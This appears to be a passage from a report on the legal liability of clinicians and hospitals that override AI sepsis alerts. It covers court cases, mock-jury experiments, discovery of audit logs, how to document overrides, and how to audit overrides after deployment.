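Capozzola and Terrence, a lawyer and a nurse who analysed the decision, report that the nurses failed to properly note the patient's temperature of 100.3°F, which would have triggered the hospital's "Code Sepsis". The court found that the nurses had breached the standard of care by failing to screen him properly, pass on relevant information and recheck abnormal vital signs. It also found the physician negligent for taking an incomplete history, not reading the nursing notes and not examining him thoroughly. On causation, the court concluded that admitting him would have led to earlier antibiotics and a better outcome. It awarded about $1.05 million and later added another $1 million.

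The missing temperature kept the protocol from starting, so nobody in this case overrode an alert. The decision supports holding staff responsible for the information a screen depends on, and for examining the patient whether or not the screen triggers an alert. It offers little guidance on cases where a physician receives an alert, examines the patient and disagrees with it.

The temperature converts to 37.9°C, while Medicare's SEP-1 measure counts a fever as a sign of inflammation only above 38.3°C. If Capozzola and Terrence's account is right, the hospital's screen used a lower cutoff. At a hospital with a higher one, the same patient might have had a weaker claim against the nurses, though the claim against the physician would have been much the same.

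Regulators can also criticise staff for not following a mandatory protocol. New Zealand's Health and Disability Commissioner reviewed the care of a woman whose early-warning score required urgent escalation. The nurse in charge and two doctors knew she was deteriorating, but the commissioner found no evidence that anyone had made the mandatory rapid response call or consulted a senior doctor after the morning round.

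Claims involving AI are only beginning to appear. In October 2025, an executive at The Doctors Company, a large malpractice insurer, told Medical Economics that no documented American malpractice case had centred on AI (*The new malpractice frontier*, 2025). *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review from October 2026, reports that the body that handles negligence claims for England's National Health Service has since received its first claims naming AI as a possible factor. Many malpractice claims end in settlements, which could hide other cases involving AI.

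### Price, Gerke and Cohen's grid

Because there are so few court decisions, lawyers have had to reason from general principles. *Potential Liability for Physicians Using Artificial Intelligence* (2019), by Nicholson Price, Sara Gerke and Glenn Cohen, sets out eight situations, which differ in whether the software recommends standard care, whether its advice is right for the patient, and whether the physician follows it. This report adds the sepsis examples below.

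| Advice | Right for this patient? | Physician's response | Sepsis example | Likely result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Yes | Follows | Gives prompt antibiotics for septic shock | No injury, no liability |
| Standard | Yes | Rejects | Dismisses the alert, and the patient goes untreated | Injury and liability |
| Standard | No | Follows | Gives the usual fluid to a patient whose heart failure nobody could have known about | Injury, no liability |
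| Standard | No | Rejects | Suspects heart failure and withholds the fluid | No injury, no liability |
| Nonstandard | Yes | Follows | Gives much less fluid than usual, as the model advises | No injury, no liability |
| Nonstandard | Yes | Rejects | Gives the usual volume, which proves too much | Injury, no liability |
| Nonstandard | No | Follows | Gives much less fluid than usual, and the patient's circulation fails | Injury and liability |
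| Nonstandard | No | Rejects | Gives the usual volume, which works | No injury, no liability |

Only two rows of the table show liability, and in both the physician departed from standard care and the patient was harmed. The software's advice does not change the result. Radiology Business' *How radiologists can avoid malpractice lawsuits when using AI* summarises the argument that physicians who want to avoid lawsuits should therefore use AI to confirm what physicians already do, even though this gives up much of what the technology might offer.

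HealthExec reported that Price and his colleagues expected courts to accept AI advice as an excuse for departing from standard care well before holding physicians liable for rejecting it.

The grid works best when everyone knows what standard care is. A chemotherapy drug has a usual dose, but standard care after a sepsis alert depends on whether the patient has sepsis, and physicians often disagree about that. Standard care includes prompt antibiotics for sepsis but not for heart failure. The second row is therefore too harsh for many overrides. A physician who examined the patient, had good reasons to suspect heart failure and arranged another check in two hours may have met the standard of care even if the patient had sepsis.

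The dialysis patient's case raises the same problem in reverse. The hospital's lawyer could argue that 2.1 litres is standard care for septic shock, which would put the injury in the third row, where there is no liability. The patient's lawyer could argue that it was never standard for someone whose kidneys can't remove the fluid. Experts would testify for both sides, and the result would depend on which experts the jury believed.

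### Deferring to a better machine

Berz, a legal scholar at Oxford, argues that physicians have no duty to obey software just because it performs better than the average physician. The legal test is whether a doctor acted reasonably, given what a person in that position could understand and weigh, and a model's average accuracy doesn't establish what was reasonable for a particular patient. The model may have been trained on patients unlike this one, and following it in every case could improve average outcomes while harming small groups for whom it performs poorly.

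Berz would recognise a duty to follow a tool's recommendation only if the tool is lawful, suitable for the patient and endorsed for use by a body such as NICE, which issues clinical guidance in England. The clinician must also be able to understand in medical terms why the tool made the recommendation. Once those conditions are met, a doctor who declines the advice needs a reason based on the patient or on the tool's known limits, not just a general unease about computers.

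Berz also argues that a patient would have to show that the machine was better than the doctor who rejected its advice, since doctors vary in skill. This is the least convincing step in the argument. As Berz explains earlier, English negligence law compares doctors with a reasonably competent colleague so that courts don't have to measure each doctor's ability. It would be odd to drop that approach when the comparison is with software, particularly since a below-average doctor probably has the most to gain from following the software's advice.

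Others expect the law to be more demanding. Berz quotes a 2019 article by Michael Froomkin and colleagues, who predicted that malpractice law would require the use of diagnostic machines in some fields once they had been shown to outperform people. Berz accepts that a tool can become part of ordinary competent practice over time, so the two views differ mainly on how much proof a court should require and who should provide it.

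The argument doesn't yet apply to sepsis. The validation studies compared alerts with a later diagnosis and didn't test whether the software outperforms a physician who has just examined the patient. Epic's sepsis module would also fail Berz's condition about understanding wherever clinicians can't find the reasons for its score. Berz's article is about English law, so an American court might find it persuasive but wouldn't have to follow it.

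Gerke has become more open to the idea that jurors will favour physicians who follow AI. In Medical Economics' *Inside AI malpractice law* (2025), she said that confirming a physician's own judgement remains the safest use of AI for now. But she thought, partly because of an experiment with potential jurors, that jurors may come to see following AI as the reasonable choice, even when its advice departs from standard care.

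### What mock jurors decided

For the experiment in *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?* (2021), Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer recruited a representative sample of 2,000 American adults. Each participant read about a physician treating ovarian cancer with advice from an AI system. The system recommended either the standard dose of a drug or five times as much, the physician accepted or rejected the advice, and the patient was harmed in every version. Participants then rated, from 1 to 7, whether a reasonable physician could have made the same decision. The researchers excluded about a third of the participants, mostly for failing comprehension checks, but the results held with everyone included.

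Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues (2026), in *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability*, repeated the experiment with 1,202 American adults in 2023. These are the average ratings, and a higher one suggests less risk of liability:

| What the physician did | Tobia and colleagues | Tacconelli and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Gave the standard dose, as the AI advised | 5.77 | 5.45 |
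| Gave the standard dose against the AI's advice | 4.55 | 5.03 |
| Gave the high dose, as the AI advised | 5.09 | 5.16 |
| Gave the high dose against the AI's advice | 3.87 | 4.74 |

The first two rows describe the same dose and the same harm, so the difference between them comes from the AI's advice. Going against that advice lowered the physician's score by 1.22 points in the first experiment and 0.42 in the second. The gap between the last two rows is the same size in each experiment. The hypothesis was that the standard dose would protect a physician whatever the AI recommended, but it gave less protection than that. The effect may be smaller in the second experiment because people have become less impressed by AI, or because the survey differed slightly.

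Tacconelli and colleagues also surveyed 248 German physicians, because German courts rely heavily on court-appointed medical experts. The physicians, too, rated a physician who accepted standard advice as more reasonable than one who rejected it (6.03 against 5.31). Jurors' inexperience therefore doesn't seem to be the whole explanation.

A second group of researchers, led by Michael Bernstein at Brown University, studied mistakes in reading scans. In their 2025 experiment, 1,334 American adults considered a lawsuit against a radiologist who had missed either a brain bleed or a cancer. As AuntMinnie's *If AI finds an abnormality that a radiologist misses, who's at fault?* explains, some read that an AI system had missed it too, and others that the system had found it. AZmed, a company that sells radiology software, gives these percentages for participants who sided against the radiologist:

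| Missed condition | AI also missed it | AI found it |
|---|---|---|
| Brain bleed | 50.0% | 72.9% |
| Lung cancer | 63.5% | 78.7% |

Participants were less likely to side against the radiologist when told how often the AI system was wrong. When they learned that half of its positive findings were false, the share siding against a radiologist who had dismissed its correct finding of a brain bleed fell from 72.9% to 48.8%. When the system had also missed the bleed, telling participants how often its negative results were wrong reduced the share siding against the radiologist from half to one-third, according to Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025).

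In the group's 2026 experiment, 282 participants read about a radiologist who missed a brain bleed that the AI had correctly flagged. According to AJMC's *AI Double Reads May Reduce Radiologist Malpractice Liability* (2026), 74.7% sided with the patient when the radiologist had read the scan once, already knowing about the flag, compared with 52.9% when the radiologist had read it first without AI and then again with it. The second radiologist had both looked twice and formed an independent opinion, so the experiment can't separate the effects of the two. In Penn State's *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception*, Grayson Baird, one of the researchers, said that fear of liability discourages radiologists from disagreeing with AI, which leads to extra tests and anxiety for patients.

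All of these cases were hypothetical, and none concerned sepsis. Participants read a short description without hearing opposing experts or debating a verdict with other jurors. A missed brain bleed is also easier to judge afterwards, because an expert can point to it on the scan. Sepsis develops over hours, so a physician who dismissed an alert at 9 a.m. may have been right at the time.

Still, the results suggest that a lawyer defending an override would want the jury to hear that the physician had assessed the patient before the alert arrived, or examined the patient again afterwards. The lawyer would also want the jury to hear the alert's error rate. In Michigan, 88% of the patients flagged by Epic's first model didn't have sepsis, which is much worse than the 50% error rate that helped the radiologist in Bernstein's experiment. The lawyer would need evidence in the record for both points.

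### The hospital and the vendor

The alert's high error rate may help the physician's defense but weaken the hospital's, since the patient's lawyer can ask why the hospital kept using a tool that was wrong so often. Hospitals are generally liable for the negligence of clinicians they employ. They can also be liable for their own failures, and Medical Economics lists testing AI tools, training staff and auditing results among a hospital's duties.

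A patient whom a poor detector missed would still have to prove causation. In the earlier calculation for 1,000 admissions at Michigan, Epic's first model missed 47 patients with sepsis and the second missed 28. If the second model caught everyone the first did, it would also catch 19 of those 47, or 40%. So even if a hospital was careless to keep the first model, the second probably wouldn't have flagged the patient. The figure is rough, but it shows that such a claim would be hard to win on accuracy alone.

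Claims about how a hospital set up its alert system may be easier to prove. In one malpractice claim, a patient's vital signs met the criteria for an alert, but the hospital had exempted people in the emergency waiting room from alerts. Expert Institute's *Electronic Medical Record Error Leads To Accidental Discharge Of Sepsis Patient* describes another case, without names, in which the record system and the nurse had both identified sepsis, but the physician never saw the notification and sent the patient home. The patient then had a stroke and went into a coma. An expert on hospital administration called it "airtight negligence", but that is one consultant's opinion, and no court had ruled on the case. In cases like these, the patient can point to a specific choice the hospital made and argue that a different one would have brought a physician to the bedside.

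An unworkable protocol can also expose a hospital to liability. If the hospital requires a full fluid dose after every alert, makes no exception for dialysis patients and forbids nurses to pause the infusion, an injured patient can argue that the hospital was negligent in adopting the rule. A nurse who follows it may also be liable, because nurses have their own standard of care and may have to question a plainly dangerous order. If a protocol requires an examination within ten minutes on a ward where one nurse has eight patients, staff will break it regularly, and future plaintiffs can use each failure as evidence.

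Patients can sue the vendor under product liability law for defective software design or inadequate warnings. The vendor can respond that the hospital chose the threshold, as Epic did when it answered the Michigan study. Under the learned intermediary doctrine, a manufacturer generally meets its duty to warn by warning the physician, which leaves much of the risk with the physician. Manufacturers may also argue that federal authorisation blocks some state-law claims. A Louisiana court considered that argument in *Dickson v. Dexcom* (2024), which didn't directly involve AI but concerned a medical device that had come to market through one of the routes AI products use.

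The vendor contract can also affect liability, because it may require the hospital to cover the vendor's losses or the vendor to cover the hospital's. A hospital should settle this before it buys a sepsis detector, and should ask its insurer which losses its policy would cover. According to Medical Economics, some insurers now add terms for organisations that rely heavily on AI, and these often limit cover to uses the FDA has approved. Many sepsis detectors have never been through FDA review.

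## Documenting an override

A physician may be sued over a dismissed sepsis alert months or years after the shift, by which time the reason for dismissing it may be forgotten. The defence then depends on what the physician wrote at the time and what the hospital's software recorded automatically.

### What the software records

When a sepsis alert fires, the hospital's systems can store the score, the time, who saw the message, how long it stayed open, which button they pressed and any reason they gave. Little of this appears in the chart that clinicians read and write in, and much of it goes into the audit log, a separate database that they don't see, as two lawyers who represent patients explain in *Blazing a Trail* (Trial Magazine, 2017). Every action adds a row to the log with the time, the user, the device and what the user did, even if the user only opened a test result and changed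 nothing.

Replies to alerts may be stored in yet another place. In *Why do users override alerts?*, Liu, McCoy and colleagues (2024) used a data warehouse for the Epic record system to find 85,886 comments that Vanderbilt's clinicians had typed into alerts in a single year. A hospital can also set up an alert so that the reply fills in a field in the patient's record, as *Agile Acceptance Test–Driven Development of Clinical Decision Support Advisories* describes for an alert about swallowing tests.

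| Information | Where hospitals usually keep it | Can a plaintiff get it? |
|---|---|---|
| Vital signs, test results, orders and notes | Chart | Yes |
| Who opened which part of the record, and when | Audit log | Often, with a specific request |
| The alert, the button pressed and any reason | Audit log or a reporting database, sometimes also the chart | Often, but the plaintiff may have to ask for it by name |
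| The score, the threshold and the software version | Depends on the product | Probably, if anyone saved them |
| A committee's review of the case | Peer-review file | Usually not, though states differ |

The score is the easiest item to lose because the software recalculates it several times an hour, and the hospital may later retrain the model or move the threshold. A hospital that wants to reconstruct what a physician saw should save all three items in that row with each alert. In 2025, federal certification rules required record systems to export at least the alert, the action taken, any feedback, the user, the date and the location, according to ONC's *Decision support interventions* (2025), but that list doesn't include the score.

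ONC has since finalized its HTI-5 proposal. Pennic (2026) reports in *ONC Finalizes HTI-5 Deregulatory Rule to Cut $1.55B in Health IT Compliance* that the rule revises the same set of requirements and drops the AI model cards. A hospital should therefore ask its vendor whether the export still works. A lawyer who wants to show a jury how often the alert was wrong may have to rely on the hospital's own testing. According to ONC's *HTI-5 Proposed Rule Chart*, the agency had planned to stop certifying audit logs and their resistance to tampering, but Pennic reports that the final rule kept the basic privacy and security requirements. Either way, hospitals have their own federal duty to record activity in their systems.

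An audit log can show a lot about how a physician responded to an alert. *Use of Electronic Health Record Access and Audit Logs* examined what 75 primary-care physicians did in the two days after opening 799 alerts, such as looking at test results or stopping a drug. A lawyer could do the same for one physician and one sepsis alert. But the log can't show time spent at the bedside, and *Narrative Review of Electronic Health Record Systems in Anesthesia* warns that logs vary in detail and accuracy. A physician who examines the patient carefully and then closes the alert in two seconds may leave the same entries as one who closes it without examining the patient.

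### What a plaintiff can obtain

Each side in a lawsuit can demand relevant documents from the other through a process called discovery. Patients' lawyers have had growing success in obtaining audit logs, though judges have disagreed about how strong a reason the lawyers must give. In *Vargas v. Lee*, a New York case about care after surgery, the trial judge refused the request because courts didn't routinely order such data without good cause. An appeal court reversed that ruling in 2019, according to the Journal of AHIMA, a publication for health-records professionals.

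In a sepsis case from western New York, the parents of Ava Whitehead, who died in February 2013 a day after a hospital treated her, asked for the hospital's peer-review file, sepsis protocols and audit log. In *Whitehead v Kaleida Health*, Supreme Court, Niagara County, ordered the hospital to hand over only the protocols. The case carries a 2015 date, although the judge heard the arguments in June 2018. The hospital said it had written the protocols after Ava's death, but the judge still ordered their release and left open whether a jury could see them. The judge denied the request for the log because the parents already knew which nurse had done the tests they were asking about.

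They might do better now, because in April 2026 the appeal court that covers Niagara County upheld an order for a hospital's audit logs in *Harms v. Lewis*. The defendants had said the logs were no longer available, but sworn testimony contradicted them, according to eDiscovery Today's *Information Obtained During the Depositions Leads to Re-Opening Discovery* (2026). The same month, in *De La Rosa v New York & Presbyt. Hosp* (2026), a case about a patient's suicide, the Supreme Court in New York County ordered logs for 37 days of hospital care, over the objection that the family was on a "fishing expedition". The witnesses disagreed about what the hospital had known, and the logs could help settle the question.

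*Pandora's Box EMR's Audit Trail*, a survey by the defence firm Marshall Dennehey, describes courts that ordered audit logs to establish who received certain medical information, and one that refused a request that referred only generally to the timing of care. A family suing over a dismissed sepsis alert would usually have a specific reason to request the logs, because they need to know whether the physician saw the alert. A federal magistrate judge in Kentucky also let a plaintiff inspect an Epic record on site, according to Bricker Graydon's *Kentucky court allows on-site inspection of electronic medical records in malpractice case*. That could matter for a pop-up alert, since a printed chart rarely shows what was on the screen.

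Peer-review privilege protects a hospital's internal review of a case, so that colleagues can criticise care frankly. It generally doesn't protect the underlying facts. The judge in *De La Rosa* held that the privilege didn't cover what a physician personally knew about the patient's care, or the existence of general departmental policies. A federal court in Illinois held that it didn't cover audit logs either, according to *Is Metadata Privileged?* in Mid-Atlantic Health Law TOPICS. If a committee decides that an override was careless, its discussion will often stay confidential, but reviewing the physician's click and typed reason doesn't make those records confidential.

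The protection also varies by state. According to The Hospitalist, a magazine for hospital physicians, Florida's supreme court has read a federal law on patient-safety records narrowly, reasoning that Congress meant it to improve care, not to shield providers. A hospital should get local legal advice before it promises staff that a review will stay private.

Withholding audit logs can hurt a hospital more than producing them. In a case about the delivery of a baby, a court entered a judgment of liability against a large health system after two years of argument over the record and its audit log, according to *Sanctions against health system demonstrate that it's time to get serious* (2022).

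### What malpractice lawyers say about dismissed alerts

Pamela Popp, a lawyer and the chief risk officer of a claims-management company, said in *Ignored Red Flags in ED Missed Sepsis Claims* (2018) that a patient's lawyer can use a disregarded sepsis alert to prove negligence. She said staff who disagree with an alert "need to do more than just click it closed" and should show that they considered sepsis and had good reasons to do something else. She thinks an explanation helps the defence even if the physician turned out to be wrong.

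Two other lawyers gave similar advice in *Did EP Override Safety Prompt for No Apparent Reason?* (2018). Kenneth Rashbaum recommended putting the reason in a progress note if the alert has no field for it. Joan Cerniglia-Lowensen warned that if the chart doesn't explain the override, a physician's later testimony can look self-serving. Patients' lawyers often argue that a prompt represents the hospital's standard of care. She answered that prompts are guidance and the decision belongs to the physician. That argument is harder to make at a hospital whose protocol is mandatory.

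This is the opinion of practitioners who see the cases that go wrong. Lawyers don't hear about the thousands of dismissed alerts that harm nobody. The main verdict in Popp's article, $20.6 million for the family of a woman who died after giving birth, was based on abnormal blood results, not a dismissed alert. In *Millerd*, the Arkansas case, the alert never fired.

The mock-jury experiments with radiologists support the claim that a contradicted alert hurts the defence, but they didn't compare doctors who had written down their reasons with doctors who hadn't. The case of the emergency physician who won a missed-sepsis suit by showing careful reasoning is encouraging, but physicians who write good notes may also give better care, so it is hard to credit the note alone. Advising physicians to document their reasons seems sensible only because doing so takes little effort and fits how juries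 decide.

### Three notes about one patient

Suppose an alert fires at 21:04 for a 74-year-old woman with chronic heart failure. Her pulse is 104, she is taking 26 breaths a minute, and her lactate is 2.4 mmol/L. The physician examines her, decides that her heart is the likelier cause, and declines the bundle at 21:20. At 22:30 a nurse records a temperature of 38.6°C, and ten minutes later the night physician orders antibiotics for pneumonia. The woman dies of sepsis three days later. The first physician could have documented the override in any of these ways:

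- **A bare click.** The physician closes the alert and writes nothing.
- **A stock phrase.** "Alert reviewed. Not consistent with sepsis. Will continue to monitor."
- **A short note with reasons.** "21:20. Examined for sepsis alert. Breathless lying flat, legs swollen, crackles at both lung bases. Temp 36.9, BP 128/74, lactate 2.4. No cough or other sign of infection. Worsening heart failure more likely. IV furosemide, chest X-ray and repeat lactate ordered. Night team to re-examine at 22:30, sooner if temp above 38 or systolic below 100."

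| Reader | Bare click | Stock phrase | Note with reasons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Night physician | Can't tell whether anyone examined her | Knows that someone rejected sepsis, but not why | Knows what has changed since 21:20 and when to look again |
| SEP-1 abstractor | Finds no suspected infection until 22:40 | Finds no suspected infection until 22:40 | Finds no suspected infection until 22:40 |
| Jury | Sees an alert that the physician closed without comment | Sees a sentence that would fit almost any patient | Can judge the decision by what the physician knew |

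The night physician gains the most from the third note. A temperature of 38.6°C is more informative to someone who knows that the patient's temperature was normal an hour earlier and that the normal reading was part of the case against infection.

The physician's choice of note makes almost no difference to the abstractor. The patient's pulse, breathing and lactate already meet two of SEP-1's three criteria, and the antibiotic order at 22:40 meets the third, so the three-hour deadline is 01:40 either way. Attributing the lactate to worsening heart failure probably wouldn't exclude it, just as attributing it to a seizure wouldn't. If the note had listed pneumonia as a possibility, the abstractor might have counted the three hours from 21:20 and expected antibiotics by 00:20. A physician who suspects pneumonia should still record it, because leaving it out would mislead the next clinician.

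The jury may see little difference between the first two entries. William McDonnell, a physician and lawyer quoted in *Here Are Common Allegations in Missed Sepsis ED Claims*, said that check boxes don't provide a legally protective explanation. The stock phrase adds little to a check box. The third note includes the other diagnoses considered, the vital signs and a reassessment, as the advisers in Kusterbeck's article recommend.

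Detailed notes also carry risks. If a nurse had charted a cough at 20:30, "no cough" in the physician's note would suggest that the physician hadn't asked or hadn't read the nursing notes. And if nobody re-examined the woman at 22:30, the note would show the patient's lawyer that the hospital had missed its own deadline. Physicians should commit to a check only if someone will be available to do it.

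### The objection to compulsory reasons

Requiring a reason for each override can produce useless text, as it did with drug alerts at two Saudi hospitals. At Vanderbilt, Liu and colleagues had to discard empty comments, single characters, and entries such as "n/a" and "ok". Copied text is worse because readers can mistake it for an assessment. A physician who routinely pastes "lungs clear, no sign of infection" may eventually paste it into the chart of a patient with pneumonia.

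If a good note like the third one takes 90 seconds, writing one for each of the 158 false alarms per 1,000 admissions in the Michigan example would take about four hours.

Requiring physicians to give a reason for overriding an alert can also lead to extra treatment, if they treat patients to avoid having to justify an override. Popp said that jurors regard giving antibiotics as "very easy", so a physician who held back to avoid overuse would find that decision hard to defend. If physicians treated only one in ten of the false alarms to avoid writing a note, about 16 people per 1,000 admissions would get antibiotics because of the requirement.

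One argument for documenting an override is that a reason written at the time protects sound judgement better than any explanation the physician gives later. The audit log records the click that dismissed the alert whether or not the physician writes a note, and without a note the patient's lawyer can offer their own explanation for it. Ganfer Shore, a New York law firm, calls the log a potential "silver bullet" for either side. The log might show that the physician opened the blood results and the X-ray before dismissing the alert, but only a note can show how they informed the decision.

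That reply is persuasive for a patient like the woman with heart failure, who had abnormal findings and a real chance of sepsis, but much weaker for someone whose alert came from a mistyped pulse. A hospital could accept a single click for obvious errors and for patients already being treated, and ask for a written reason when a clinician has examined an unwell patient and decided against the bundle. The software can fill in the vital signs, but the clinician should write the reasoning.

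### Late entries and altered records

A physician who spends the next two hours resuscitating someone else can still document the override afterwards. A proper late entry gives the time of writing, identifies the earlier event it describes, and leaves the original record intact, as in "Late entry, written 23:35, for examination at 21:20." If the patient has deteriorated since the examination, the physician should acknowledge knowing this in the entry. A jury may give a late entry less weight than a note written at 21:20, but it is honest, and the log will show when the physician wrote it.

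Changing the original entry so that the explanation seems to have always been there is far more dangerous. According to Trial Magazine, the audit log must preserve the original, altered and deleted versions of an entry. *Charting Practices to Protect Against Malpractice* describes a physician who added to a patient's chart after the patient had died of a blood clot in the lungs, writing among other things that the patient had declined a heart tracing. The log data exposed the change at trial. In another case, a child died after a late diagnosis of a trapped hernia. The delay may have been reasonable, but someone had deleted a note about the child's green vomit before the trial, and the deletion contributed to a $3.28 million verdict.

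Once a patient or lawyer signals a claim, even a truthful addition to the chart can look like tampering. Davis, a defence lawyer, advises providers to notify their insurer immediately, then follow their lawyer's instructions on preserving the record, limiting further access to it and running a report of who has opened it. The audit log also records a physician who opens the chart only out of worry. Under the technical standard for these logs, even access by lawyers and risk managers is unprivileged, according to OTLA Trial Lawyer (2023), a magazine for patients' lawyers. A physician who remembers something important at that stage should tell the defence lawyer without opening or editing the chart.

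## Checking overrides after launch

The records that lawyers ask for after a patient's death can also help a hospital find out how well its sepsis alert is working for other patients. The override rate is an obvious first measure because the software counts it automatically, but it is hard to interpret. A high rate can be reasonable when most alerts are false, as with Epic's first model. A low rate may mean that the alerts are accurate, or that declining them is so much trouble that staff treat patients they believe are well.

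For *Appropriateness of Alerts and Physicians’ Responses*, reviewers read the records behind 382 drug alerts, of which clinicians had overridden 200 and accepted 182. They judged only 28 clinically relevant. Even if all 28 were among the accepted alerts, about 85% of the accepted alerts were irrelevant, so acceptance clearly did not show that an alert was useful. The researchers chose alerts that clinicians often override, so drug alerts in general are probably relevant more often.

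Clinicians may also ignore correct alerts for good reasons. Noori, Boussina and colleagues (2025), in *A global log for medical AI*, followed 15 tetanus patients in Vietnam whose wearable sensors sent data to a warning model. Clinicians ignored more alerts about the sickest patients, although they more often judged those alerts to reflect real illness. They may have been tired of the alerts or already known how ill the patients were.

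Some overrides indicate faulty software. At Mott Children's Hospital in Michigan, routine breathing treatments set off about 15% of the sepsis alerts in intensive care, according to *Barriers and facilitators to effective electronic health record-based sepsis screening*. Training staff to take those alerts more seriously would have made things worse.

### What to measure

| Measure | What to count | A common mistake |
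|---|---|---|
| Sepsis among overridden alerts | Septic patients in a random sample of overrides, and how long they waited for treatment | Reading only the charts of patients who died |
| Harm among obeyed false alerts | Fluid overload, drug reactions and bowel infections in flagged patients without sepsis | Using SEP-1 cases, which leave these patients out |
| Time to assessment | Minutes from alert to bedside examination, including alerts nobody answered | Treating a click as an examination |
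| Antibiotic use | Courses started after alerts, how broad they were, and how many stopped within two days | Tracking only how quickly the first dose arrived |
| Workload | Alerts and minutes per nurse per shift, including repeats | Counting each patient once |
| Differences between patient groups | Each of the other measures by age, sex, race and insurance | Checking only the average |

Harm from obeying false alerts is easy to overlook because there is no treatment delay for anyone to complain about. *Adherence to stewardship recommendations for antibiotic discontinuation reduces antibiotic-associated adverse drug events* covers 253 patients on antibiotics who were unlikely to have a bacterial infection and whose teams were advised to stop the drugs. Teams that stopped within 48 hours recorded 9 adverse drug events among 114 patients (8 per 100), while teams that continued recorded 34 among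 139 (24 per 100). Because the teams chose whether to stop, the antibiotics may not explain the whole difference. The most common events were nausea and changes in the blood, and deaths did not clearly differ between the groups.

Hospitals can't take a figure for this harm from published research. *Clinical Outcomes for Emergency Department Presentations of Sepsis*, a review from May 2026, found only three papers that reported on adverse outcomes after a sepsis protocol began. Two found no increase in the infections they tracked, while the third found that the share of patients with resistant organisms rose from 0.35% to 0.72%. The harm also depends on how broad the antibiotics are. *Trends in Empiric Broad-Spectrum Antibiotic Use for Suspected Community-Onset Sepsis* found that only 9.5% of patients who received broad-spectrum antibiotics for suspected sepsis at 241 American hospitals turned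 out to have resistant organisms.

An alert that works well on average can still work badly for some groups of patients. Noori and colleagues also logged BEACON, a model at the University Hospital of Bern that warns of circulatory and respiratory failure in intensive care. Its AUROC for circulatory failure was 0.81 in women and 0.87 in men. The gap briefly crossed the researchers' warning threshold, then shrank again, probably because some of the 18-day periods they compared contained few patients. A hospital should check that a gap persists before changing anything.

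Updating a model can create such gaps. *Who Gets Re-ranked When a Clinical Model Gains New Data?* (2026) tested the effect of adding laboratory results to a clinical model. The updated model caught more of the admitted patients who had results, but their higher rankings pushed patients without results down the list. Among admitted patients without results, the share caught fell by 72% to 80% in every racial group, and from 6.3% to 0.7% for those with Medicaid coverage. The hospital should repeat its comparison of patient groups after every update.

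### Estimating how many septic patients staff turned away

Suppose an alert flags 1,000 patients in three months and clinicians override it for 600 of them. Reviewers read a random 100 of the 600 charts and find 4 patients with sepsis. If the other 500 charts are similar, about 24 of the 600 patients (4%) had sepsis. The 95% interval for that estimate runs from about 7 to 60 patients, because another random 100 charts could easily have included two or seven patients with sepsis.

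This is how the interval changes with the number of charts, if the share with sepsis stays at 4%:

| Charts read | Septic patients found | Estimate for all 600 | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 2 | 24 | 3 to 82 |
| 100 | 4 | 24 | 7 to 60 |
| 200 | 8 | 24 | 10 to 46 |
| 300 | 12 | 24 | 13 to 41 |

Halving the uncertainty takes roughly four times as many charts. The standard formula behind the table slightly overstates the uncertainty when reviewers read a large share of the overrides. With 300 of the 600 read, the true range is closer to 16 to 36 missed cases. At 20 minutes a chart, 100 charts take 33 hours and 300 take 100 hours. With 100 charts, a hospital can rule out 200 missed cases, but it can't tell whether a new rule has cut them from 24 to 15. Finding no septic patients in 100 charts wouldn't prove there were none among the 600, since the interval would still reach 22.

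Reviewers can read more charts where they expect trouble, as long as they correct for it afterwards. Say 100 of the 600 overrides happened at night, and reviewers read 50 charts from nights and 50 from days. They find three septic patients in the night charts and one in the day charts. That implies 6 among the 100 night overrides and 10 among the 500 day overrides, a total of 16. Multiplying four in 100 by 600 would give 24 again, which is too high. *Understanding physicians’ behavior toward alerts about nephrotoxic medications in outpatients* used a similar approach for drug alerts, taking 200 of its 300 charts from the clinicians who overrode most. Its reviewers didn't know any individual's override rate.

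An audit of overrides can't find patients who never triggered an alert. *Automated electronic medical record sepsis detection in the emergency department* describes a fuller check, in which reviewers read the charts of all 795 patients flagged in three months and a sample of unflagged patients. They confirmed sepsis in 44.7% of the flagged patients (95% confidence interval 41.2% to 48.2%). The interval would have been about 35% to 55% if they had read only 100 flagged patients' charts.

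Language models may make large samples cheaper to review. At the University of California San Diego, Noori and colleagues recorded the answers of one that uses patients' charts to answer the SEP-1 questions. When the hospital asked it the same question repeatedly, its answers agreed 95% of the time on average, but only 86% of the time on whether the patient had an infection. Consistent answers can still be wrong, so for now a hospital might use a model to select charts for people to read, and have them also check some of the charts it didn't select.

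### Why reviewers shouldn't know the outcome

Some of the 24 patients in the example may already have been on antibiotics when the alert fired, and others may have developed sepsis hours after a clinician correctly ruled it out, so the 24 cases are not necessarily all mistakes. To find the mistakes, someone has to judge each decision, and people judge decisions more harshly when they know the outcome was bad.

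Plaum, Visser and colleagues (2024), in *Using case vignettes to study the presence of outcome, hindsight, and implicit*, bias, asked 191 Dutch physicians to rate the care in written cases. Each physician read the same account of the care, followed by a good outcome, a bad one or none. These are the shares who called the care adequate:

| Case | Good outcome | No outcome given | Bad outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
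| Abdominal pain | 88% | 84% | 44% |
| Trauma | 43% | 31% | 9% |
| Chest pain | 24% | 8% | 5% |

The outcome made no difference in a fourth case, which described excellent care for a headache. Overrides of sepsis alerts are rarely that clear-cut. *Does Knowledge of Clinical Case Outcome Influence Supervisor Evaluation* reports a similar experiment with 62 supervisors of trainee general practitioners. They scored the same decisions 6.26 out of 10 after good outcomes and 5.25 after bad ones, where 5 or below means insufficient.

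Hiding the outcome from reviewers is awkward in a sepsis audit, because they need the later record to tell whether the patient had sepsis. The hospital can split the job so that one reviewer sees the chart only up to the override and decides whether the override was reasonable. Another reads the record of the whole stay and decides whether the patient had sepsis, using a definition fixed in advance. Physicians often disagree about the diagnosis, so two people should make that second judgement independently, with a third to settle differences. The first reviewer should also see some overrides that turned out well, or they will assume that every case they are given ended badly.

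### When treatment changes the data

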